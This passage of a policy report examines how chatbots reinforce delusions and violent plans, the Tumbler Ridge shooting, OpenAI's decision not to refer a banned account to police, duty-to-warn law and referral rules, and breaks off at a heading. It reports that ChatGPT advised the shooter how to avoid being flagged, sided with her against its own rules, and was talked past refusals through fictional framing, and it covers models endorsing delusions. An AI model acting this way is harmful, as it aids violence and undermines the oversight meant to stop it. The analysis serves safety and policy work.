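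Break reminders, which OpenAI has added to long ChatGPT sessions, are much less intrusive. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company admitted its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Many of the known cases also involve lost sleep, so suggesting a pause is sensible. But someone who believes they are saving the world can dismiss a reminder with a tap, and OpenAI's announcement gives no separate results for the reminders.

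Companies have made different choices about ending a conversation. According to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*, Claude can end a conversation but is instructed not to when users may harm themselves or others. The user can immediately start a new chat. Anthropic developed the feature for research on the possible welfare of AI systems. OpenAI plans to end chats that show a fixation on violence.

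Ending the chat stops the chatbot from adding to the story. It also removes a chance to calm the user, who may start a new chat without the context that caused the alarm. The chatbot could instead stop discussing the story but keep the conversation open so it can help the user. If the danger is serious enough that another person should be involved, ending the chat is not enough.

### What the companies say they have changed

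OpenAI says it has taught ChatGPT to recognize distress, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and encourage relationships with other people. It estimates that its October 2025 update cut undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use, compared with the August version of GPT-5. On automated tests that OpenAI wrote, compliance with its own policies rose from 27% to 92% for these conversations and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

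OpenAI still aims to let ChatGPT discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons. When staff find a serious violation, the company aims to revoke the user's access immediately. Revoking access may stop the chatbot from giving practical help, but it is also the most abrupt kind of refusal.

Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in tests where another model played the user. Anthropic later added training data on personal guidance and found half as much sycophancy in relationship advice from Opus 4.7 as from Opus 4.6, with improvement on other subjects too. Claude.ai also uses a classifier to look for suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with links to helplines when it detects them.

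Google described its changes in *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026), a month after the Gavalas family sued. The company says it has trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact." If Gemini detects a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a one-touch link to a hotline, which stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also describes protections that stop Gemini from claiming human attributes or simulating intimacy, but it lists them under measures for minors, and Jonathan Gavalas was an adult. In August, Gemini 3.1 Pro still often endorsed delusions in the replay test by Moore and colleagues.

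### Can a chatbot argue people out of a false belief?

Experiments on conspiracy theories offer some hope that a chatbot could correct a false belief as well as reinforce one. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated and extended their 2024 work. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model then gave evidence against those reasons, and the participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the exchange.

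In the second of the two new experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. After adjusting for initial belief, the difference between the groups was about 13 points (d = 0.88). Of those who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

Relevant evidence mattered more than rapport. The first experiment removed possible causes of the persuasion one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points with the standard conversation but by only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoning. Presenting the conversation as a debate, or telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

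*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found smaller effects for theories about two recent events, the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk. In each experiment, discussing the theory with a model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with having an unrelated conversation. In the Kirk experiment, it did not reduce support for political violence, which was already low at about 12. Correcting a belief therefore may not change what a person is willing to do about it.

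The method that corrects a false belief can also create one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it.

These results may not carry over to delusions, for several reasons:

- Delusions resist evidence, while many people in these experiments changed their minds.
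- A model knows a great deal about famous conspiracy theories but nothing about one man's neighbor or manager. If facts cause most of the effect, it has few to offer him.
- The model in these experiments argued against the belief from the start, whereas a chatbot in a spiral may have to contradict its own replies.
- Costello and colleagues screened out incoherent answers and people who failed attention checks, which may have excluded some people who were seriously unwell.

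The method probably has the best chance with claims an outsider can check, such as Allan Brooks's mathematics. Evidence may also help more early on, when the user is still asking whether an idea is true.

### What if the user feels betrayed or leaves?

A user who has treated a chatbot as a partner or the only witness to a discovery may experience a sudden refusal as abandonment. GPT-5.2 called Lee's earlier beliefs metaphors, which Nicholls and colleagues warn could have felt like gaslighting. They also warn that its long, numbered replies could seem cold. Aquilina and colleagues found that two safe models differed in how much they dismissed emotions. On a scale from 0 to 2, where higher scores meant more dismissive, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38, although the judge was much less reliable on this measure than on safety.

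Warmth may help keep a user in the conversation, even though a debate worked as well as a friendly exchange in the conspiracy experiments. Those participants had signed up for a short study, while a chatbot user can leave at any time for a more agreeable product. A company that measures only the safety of its own replies would count that user's departure as an improvement.

This objection is a good reason to avoid coldness and sudden reversals, but a weak reason to keep agreeing. Agreeing may keep the user talking, but the extra time does harm if the chatbot is also strengthening the delusion. A chatbot can stay warm, admit its mistake and still refuse to continue the story.

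None of the experiments described here tested these replies or safeguards on patients with psychosis. They used simulated users, old conversations or ordinary adults. Mehta and colleagues leave the effect of refusals and corrections to future work. A trial could compare an ordinary system with a modified one in patients who already use chatbots and are under a clinician's care. It would need to track conviction, distress, sleep, contact with other people, and whether patients moved to another chatbot.

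## What happened when a company saw the danger at Tumbler Ridge?

Some dangers need another person to step in, however good the chatbot's reply is. In June 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed the account of a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, and had to decide whether this was such a danger. The company banned the account and did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia.

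### The flag, the debate and the ban

An automated system at OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief addressed to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes write that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times that month. According to a lawsuit quoted in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning."

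The account then went to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Mother Jones (2026) reports that a group of staff debated the referral, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. The company banned the account for misuse.

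The Wall Street Journal first reported these events, and OpenAI later confirmed them. The people now suing OpenAI also allege that two of the employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar was likely to hurt someone badly and advised the company to alert Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has ruled on that claim.

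### The second account and the attack

Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. According to O'Leary's letter, the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

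Local police, health services and the school may have had warnings of their own. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarizes a motion in which OpenAI says that law-enforcement officers, mental-health providers and school officials with relevant evidence are in British Columbia. OpenAI also says the lawsuits will overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices." OpenAI benefits from drawing attention to other institutions, and a list of possible witnesses does not establish what any of them knew before the attack. What they knew affects how much a referral would have added, since it could have been the first warning police received or an addition to an existing file.

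### What the conversations reportedly contained

Most public knowledge of the messages comes from the journalist Mark Follman. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) gives his account, which Mother Jones first published on 24 September and The Tyee, a Canadian news site, republished in November. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken with several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

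The article does not disclose its sources, as The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out, so readers cannot tell who chose the excerpts or what came before and after them. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. A federal judge has since written that media coverage has made many of the communications public. That is some reason to think the excerpts are genuine, but it doesn't show that they are representative.

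Follman describes a user who discussed weapons, fantasized at length about mass killing and talked of becoming notorious. She also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. According to the Canadian Press summary, OpenAI banned her first account because she had sought advice about mass-killing scenarios set at a famous shopping mall.

On the second account, Van Rootselaar reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained why the earlier content had been flagged and advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. It refused some of her requests, but she got past some of those refusals with the help of fictional framing.

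Another Mother Jones report in November, which quotes several unnamed sources, describes a weapon accessory that she had made and marked with the name "Jess". ChatGPT reportedly called it "super cute" and later gave technical advice about it. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarizes that report and quotes the judge describing the user as someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

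### Which warning behaviors do the excerpts show?

The published accounts contain possible signs of at least four of the eight warning behaviors, but the excerpts alone are not enough to confirm any of them.

| Warning behavior | What the accounts describe | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Questions about weapons and attacks, some on the day of the shooting | The same questions can come from morbid curiosity, though the attack makes research the likelier explanation |
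| Identification | Interest in past shootings and a wish for notoriety | Many people take an interest in killers and never hurt anyone |
| Leakage | Scenarios of mass killing, including one with a real place as the target | A scenario is leakage only if it communicates an intent to harm |
| Fixation | Long and repeated fantasies about mass killing | The definition also requires a decline in social or working life, which the excerpts do not establish |

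The self-harm images could be part of last-resort behavior, but they don't show that she felt compelled to act. Novel aggression and an energy burst would happen mostly offline. Evidence of identification may also exist outside the chats, in the online activity that led Herberhold to class her as an "identifier".

The excerpts contain more evidence of practical help than of the other two ways a chatbot can contribute to a narrative. This help includes the advice on avoiding flags, which would have helped her hide a plan as well as pursue one. ChatGPT also expressed approval by praising the weapon accessory and, in the exchange about the ban, telling her, "You can still be twisted," which sided with her against the company's own rules.

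ChatGPT also extended the violent story by supplying content for attack scenarios. The role-play defense is weaker than usual here because the user had told the chatbot that OpenAI had banned her for violent content. A novelist might make similar requests, but if that message was still in the model's context, it was a reason to doubt that the scenarios were only fiction. The excerpts quoted in news reports don't show a delusion or a grievance that ChatGPT justified, so the case looks quite different from those of Soelberg and Gavalas.

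### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February 2026, two days after Canadian ministers met with the company. She writes that OpenAI consulted mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" about when a conversation warrants a referral. The most important change is that a case can now qualify for referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Outside specialists in mental health and behavior now help with difficult cases.

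The letter also promises:

- a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- referrals to local sources of help when ChatGPT knows where a user is
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic reviews of the thresholds that the automated systems use

O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today." The company is conceding that its old criteria missed a case it now thinks the police should see, but this doesn't show that the reviewers misapplied those criteria. OpenAI also made this judgment knowing what the user had gone on to do.

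If OpenAI had already loosened its criteria before February, it could have applied the new ones to accounts it had recently banned. Van Rootselaar's would have been an obvious case to reopen, because staff had argued over it. The letter doesn't mention such a review, and its promises concern future cases.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

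### The lawsuits and investigations

*Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes an early lawsuit, filed in the B.C. Supreme Court by March. The girl survived with serious injuries. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT gave the shooter "information, guidance and assistance" and that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities. The two allegations are separate, so a court could hold OpenAI responsible for what the chatbot wrote even if it found that a referral would have achieved nothing, or it could hold the company responsible only for failing to notify the authorities.

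Most of the litigation has moved to California, where OpenAI is based. Victims' families filed seven suits there in April, according to a New York Times report reposted by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) covered a second wave in early September. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

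The province then sued as well. *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026) includes the attorney general's statement of 21 September. The suit accuses the company of failing to notify the authorities about the chats, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). McIntyre counted 41 suits by 19 November, with the local school district also among the plaintiffs.

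OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little compensation. By mid-September, the company had also filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

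In a motion on 18 November, OpenAI and Altman argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. They also denied having a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, had compared the company to a psychotherapist because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

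The free speech argument applies much more to what ChatGPT wrote to the user than to what employees did after they read the account, because telling the police would not have required ChatGPT to write anything different.

OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not given compelling reasons to seal them and ordered that most be released on 8 December. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. Conversations about weapons and explosives are excluded for now, while the parties draft a narrow proposal for sealing them. The release should let outsiders check the published excerpts against their context. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

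The RCMP is still investigating the shooting. In September Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies accountable. The province's privacy commissioner is examining, among other things, whether ChatGPT's use of personal information was appropriate given "the potential for responses to influence behaviour." The commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

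### Where did the process fail?

OpenAI may have failed in four different ways, each with its own remedy. The common summary of the case, "OpenAI saw the danger and did nothing," doesn't distinguish between them.

Detection worked on the banned account, which software found among hundreds of millions of users and sent to people who took it seriously. Nobody outside the company knows whether it worked on the other account. Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged that account and what the company did if so, but he has had no answer. If the systems never flagged it, the reported advice on avoiding flags may be part of the reason. A better classifier would help when an account goes unflagged, but it would have made no difference in June 2025, when the software did find the banned account.

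It is harder to assess whether the reviewers judged the threshold correctly. The attack came eight months later, so the danger may not have been imminent in June. The reviewers could therefore have applied their rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was at fault. Targeted violence usually takes weeks or months to develop, so requiring imminent danger rules out much of the time when someone could intervene. That requirement suits a suicidal crisis better than a slowly developing plan, but without it the rule would also cover many more people who will never attack anyone.

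An outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that summer to judge whether this case stood out. Much of the disturbing material published since September also seems to come from the later account, which the reviewers could not have read in June.

The ban was a weak response to the danger OpenAI's staff were debating. It quickly ended the help ChatGPT could give through that account and avoided sending police to the home of someone who might have been harmless. But a ban affects only the user's access to one product. It does not address a grievance, a mental illness or guns in the house, and it does not alert relatives, doctors or police. The company also loses its view of the user, who may return under another account or move to a competitor.

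A ban also shows the user that someone has noticed. That may deter some people, but Van Rootselaar reportedly used the experience to learn what had given her away. A person who already feels wronged may see the ban as another rejection. These risks don't mean OpenAI should have left the account open, but a company that bans someone because of possible violence still has to decide what else to do about that person.

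The clearest technical failure was that OpenAI's system for linking a user's accounts did not work. The company found the attacker's other account after learning the attacker's name, which suggests that some identifying detail was available to match, though O'Leary doesn't explain how the search worked. Linking the accounts would have let reviewers read both histories together and see that the ban had not ended the user's interest in mass killing.

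The conversation also contained a clue. When a user tells a chatbot that the company banned their earlier account for violent content, that message links the two accounts, and software could look for such messages without collecting phone numbers or payment details. Some would be harmless complaints about a ban, but a reviewer would know to look for the earlier account and could check it before doing anything more.

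### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

A referral in June 2025 would have given the police the shooter's name eight months before the attack. They could have spoken to the family, compared the chats with anything local services knew, and asked about weapons. According to the Times report, the shooter took two guns from her home. Removing them would have made an attack harder.

But a referral would have worked only if several things went right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 60% chance that the police would take the report seriously and reach her, a 40% chance that they would then find grounds to do something useful, and a 50% chance that the effect would last until February. The chance of preventing the attack would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12%. That is far too low to say that a referral would have saved eight lives, but it could still be high enough to justify one,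 depending on how many harmless people the company would report to the police under the same rule.

Each step seems to have been uncertain. Officers might have read the scenarios as fiction or found no crime. Van Rootselaar might have seemed calm, or hidden her plans more carefully afterward. The scenarios reportedly named a mall, but the attack was at her home and a school, so guarding the mall would not have protected the victims. A referral would have been useful mainly as information about her.

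If the police already knew her, they might have dismissed the report as repeating what they had already heard, or it might have helped them see how earlier concerns fit together. The FBI's sample of active shooters shows that reports can fail to prevent an attack, but it leaves out any attacks that a report did prevent.

Hindsight also affects how people read the chats. Someone who knows about the shooting will find it hard to read a violent scenario as the reviewers did, among many others from users who went on to do nothing. The best answer to this objection is that two employees allegedly recommended calling the police before anyone knew the outcome. Their recommendation would count for more if the public knew how often they had made the same one about people who turned out to be harmless.

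An independent team could test the June decision by mixing the account, as it stood then, with similar accounts from the same month. Threat assessors would then decide which accounts they would refer, without knowing which one was being tested. If most assessors referred this account and few others, OpenAI's reviewers had enough to act on. If they referred half the accounts, the case for a referral would depend on accepting many false alarms.

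## Who should be told, and at what threshold?

The OpenAI staff who read Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 debated telling one outside party, the police. A company can also alert a friend, a parent, a crisis service or a threat assessment team. If the user turns out to pose no threat, a worried call from a sister does little harm, but a police visit can do a lot, so the amount of evidence needed should depend on who is told.

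### Five possible recipients

The table runs roughly from the least intrusive recipient to the most.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted contact chosen by the user | Call, visit, stay the night, help the user see a doctor | The user never chose anyone, or the contact shares the delusion or is its target |
| A parent of a minor | All of the above, and remove weapons from the home | The parent dismisses the warning or is the person in danger |
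| A crisis line | Listen, calm the user and suggest local care | The user doesn't call |
| A threat assessment team | Compare the chats with what a school, employer or clinic knows, and manage the case for months | No team covers the user, or a team keeps a file on a harmless person |
| The police | Question the user, protect the target, stop an attack | Officers frighten or hurt a harmless person, or find no crime and leave |

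OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the first option works in practice. Since May, an adult user has been able to nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team then reviews the case and usually aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, but none of the chat itself.

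The feature covers only self-harm, so the man who sees a code in his neighbor's porch light would not trigger it unless he also wrote about hurting himself. Extending it to delusions would be fairly easy to justify, because users would consent in advance, while they were well. Someone with bipolar disorder might want a sister to know if they began writing all night about a secret mission. Extending it to violence is riskier, because the person notified could be the subject of the user's delusions, as Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother was. A notice could put someone in that position in more danger unless it included a warning to be careful.

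Parents can similarly link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them when its reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, though parents can't read the conversations. Distress is a reasonable basis for alerts about suicide risk but a poor one for alerts about planned violence, because attackers often grow calmer as their plans become firm.

A crisis line such as 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, usually depends on the user to call. That protects privacy, but a man who believes he has uncovered a plot may not think he is in crisis. Chatbots can also show the number too often. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies afraid of lawsuits will show it even when nobody has mentioned suicide, or cut conversations off. A user who has dismissed the same banner many times may ignore it when he needs help.

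A threat assessment team is suited to a grievance that is getting worse but poses no immediate threat. But many teams belong to a school, university or employer, so an unemployed adult living alone may not have access to one. The police are the obvious choice when an attack is about to begin, though they can misjudge the danger, as they did in the case that established a therapist's duty to protect.

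### The therapist's duty

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes the case of *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They concluded that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her, and her parents sued.

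In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone the therapist can reasonably identify, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The doctors in that case had told the police, so it is an early example of a failed referral. The victim's parents argued that someone should also have warned her or her family.

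Later law limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in county custody had threatened to kill a child in the neighborhood, and he killed a boy within a day of his release. The same court found no duty to warn because he had not identified a particular victim. Under a 1985 California statute, therapists could be held liable only if the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Since 2013 the statute has described a duty to "protect", which a therapist can meet by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

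Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a therapist to disclose a threat, and four that recognize no such duty.

### Does the duty fit a chatbot company?

A company has no clinical relationship with its users and sees only text. OpenAI has denied that it owes a therapist's duty, partly because neither it nor ChatGPT holds a license. Lior thinks courts could extend the duty anyway. She reads the duty as based on special knowledge of a danger and responsibility for the person who poses it, neither of which requires a license.

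When staff have read an account, it is easier to establish what the company knew than whether the danger was imminent. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* quotes the March 2026 suit over a girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge, which alleges that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning". If that is true, the company knew a great deal, but a rule about imminent danger tends to exclude long-range plans.

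Therapists and chatbot companies also differ in the confidentiality they promise. A therapist who warns a potential victim breaks a professional promise, whereas a general-purpose chatbot company has made a weaker one. Lior and a commentary in Fortune (2026) both conclude that it is therefore easier to justify giving the company a duty to act. The argument is legally sensible, but it treats users' weaker protection as a reason to disclose more about them. People often confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, whatever the terms of service allow the company to disclose.

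A founder of OpenAI has suggested that conversations with AI tools might deserve the kind of privilege that therapy has. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the lab's co-director Ryan Calo replies that such protection would not necessarily apply when harm is pending. Stronger privacy and a duty to warn can therefore coexist, as they do in therapy.

Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. Lior points out that trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a content reviewer has less training and information. The reviewer cannot see whether a user is joking, ask a follow-up question or notice that he looks worse than last week. Many violent chats also name no victim. Under the rule in *Thompson*, a fantasy about an unnamed school might create no duty to warn.

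These errors do more harm at scale. A therapist treats dozens of patients, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, so even a careful company would report many harmless people if it acted on weak evidence. A broad duty could also give companies a reason to stop monitoring, because a company that didn't monitor would know of no threats. Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness now that the risk is well known, but no court has decided such a case.

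Poddar's doctors had not encouraged him, but a company's chatbot that has spent weeks telling a man that his manager plotted against him may have added to the danger. That is a reason to expect more of the company than of a therapist, at least in correcting the story and having a person review the user's account.

The analogy fits best with the limited duty that Lior proposes as a starting point, which covers conversations that automated systems have already flagged as potentially dangerous. It would fit better if the duty began when a trained person had read the flagged account and found a serious danger. A court could then ask an ordinary negligence question, whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a "product" with a defect.

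### What the companies say they do

OpenAI's wording on police referrals has become firmer. In August 2025, it said it "may" refer cases to police when they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. In its April 2026 policy, it says it notifies police when conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Under both versions, staff review a case before any referral.

The threshold no longer requires a stated target, means and timing, but the danger must still be imminent. A reviewer could infer imminent danger from last-resort language even if the user names no date. However, a plan that is still months from completion may not meet the threshold.

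The company treats suicide differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy, and the trusted-contact feature later gave it someone else to notify. This division is sensible because a friend can often help a suicidal person and is less likely to frighten them than a visit from the police.

*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", without requiring that the harm be imminent. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes a narrower exception from Anthropic's page on government requests, for an emergency that may cause "imminent physical harm or death". The two passages cover different situations,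 so neither gives a clear threshold for referrals that Anthropic initiates.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. If the threat had been real, that could have been too late. It is unclear when staff first read the message. Because the target was the company's own leader, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic handles threats to strangers.

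In September, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Brinsa objects that outsiders cannot learn who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall below the threshold for reporting, but doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

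Lior reports an allegation in the Gavalas suit that Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that the company never restricted it. He had reportedly uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A flag may mean only that software matched a category, so Google's employees may not have known of the danger despite the 38 flags. But a person should review an account after several flags in a short time, because by then a hotline number has evidently not solved the problem.

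A referral about a possible joint narrative should include both sides of the relevant exchange and note what the reviewers could not establish. In the Brazilian case that OpenAI cited as a success, the company sent information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the accused man's lawyer says investigators received only the man's queries and none of ChatGPT's replies. If so, they could not tell whether he or the chatbot had proposed an idea.

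OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country. Companies already count other kinds of reports, such as the 12,614 that Anthropic lists from January to June 2026, which came from matching files against known child sexual abuse material. Violent intent can't be detected by matching known files, so counts alone would not be enough. A useful report would also include how many referrals police acted on and how many were mistaken.

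### The New York University framework

The New York University Center on Tech Policy has proposed a framework for violent planning on chatbots. It separates what a provider does on its own service from what it reports to the government. According to the Social Science Research Council, the framework has three main routes:

- A credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence goes to the authorities after a person has reviewed it.
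- The provider has discretion over content that is concerning but not clearly illegal.
- The 988 line is a possible source of support when the case is linked to a personal crisis.

Suppose the man who blames his former manager writes that he will go to the office on Friday and kill the manager. After human review, that message would be a clear candidate for referral to the police. If he instead spends weeks describing how much the manager deserves to suffer, the provider could restrict the chat, offer help or watch for changes without telling the police. If he writes that he wants to die, the response could include the 988 crisis line.

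Covered providers would have to maintain, disclose and follow a violence escalation policy. They would have no general duty to monitor conversations, and would be held accountable for whether they carried out the policy in good faith. This is meant to avoid punishing a company for every attack it failed to predict. Disclosing the policy would also give users some notice of what could lead to a report.

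The framework has two weak points. First, a company could write an undemanding policy and follow it, so disclosure helps only if regulators, customers or courts can object to a bad policy. A legal minimum for the policy would help. Second, without a duty to monitor, a company can monitor very little and so find few cases. The law could require a provider to state which of its services it monitors for violence, without requiring it to read everyone's chats.

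"Specific and imminent" is also a strict test. It would probably have left the June 2025 decision in the Tumbler Ridge case to OpenAI's discretion, unless the messages contained a clearer plan than the published accounts describe. That may be the right threshold for telling the police, but someone else would still need to receive the cases just below it.

### Laws and bills

Most of the new American laws concern suicide and self-harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* counts nearly a dozen states that require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect such content and connect users to crisis resources. None of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation. State attorneys general usually enforce them, and individuals can also sue in several states, including California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

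California's law requires a protocol for preventing a chatbot from producing suicidal ideation, according to Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. This requirement would not cover a man who wants to kill his manager but does not want to die.

A separate California bill would set rules for how chatbots respond to a "credible crisis expression", which a California State Assembly analysis explains as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. After a user's first such statement, the chatbot would have to encourage them to seek human support and refer them to the 988 crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the statement in context and documented what to do.

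The pause would stop a chatbot from extending a violent story, but it would also leave a person in crisis without a reply until moderators finished their review. The bill's value would therefore depend heavily on how fast they worked. A threshold of two statements in 72 hours is simple to apply, but it would miss a plan that emerged over several weeks.

New York lawmakers have considered banning chatbot discussions "suited for licensed professionals". The ban would apply to some conversations about delusions, but it would not specify when a company should warn anyone. Techdirt objects that such rules could deprive people of useful support. A narrower rule could forbid chatbots from posing as therapists but let them discuss a user's fears.

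Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) refers to nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year. Which products a bill covers matters as much as what it requires. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape the rules to exempt some key products. A law that covered only companion apps could miss a general assistant such as Gemini, even though Gavalas's family says it acted as his wife.

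In Canada, the attack at Tumbler Ridge has led to calls for change. Owen and Hayes's brief is about adding chatbots to a revised Online Harms Act, which would cover more than self-harm if it included violent content. British Columbia's former attorney general asked for amendments to the Criminal Code. OpenAI has promised a direct contact with Canadian police, but this is a company commitment that it could change.

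Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Article 8 rules out a general duty to monitor. Together, these rules resemble the New York University framework, except that the Act's test is a suspected crime rather than an imminent threat. It is less clear how much of a chatbot the Act covers, though Anthropic publishes reports under it for certain features of Claude.ai.

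AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes letters signed on 3 December by 21 American prosecutors, who want companies to act before legislators do. They ask for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, and for referral of serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, and the user could not turn it off by calling the conversation role-play. This would close a common loophole, but a novelist whom the system had misread would need a way to reach a human reviewer.

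### The civil-liberties case

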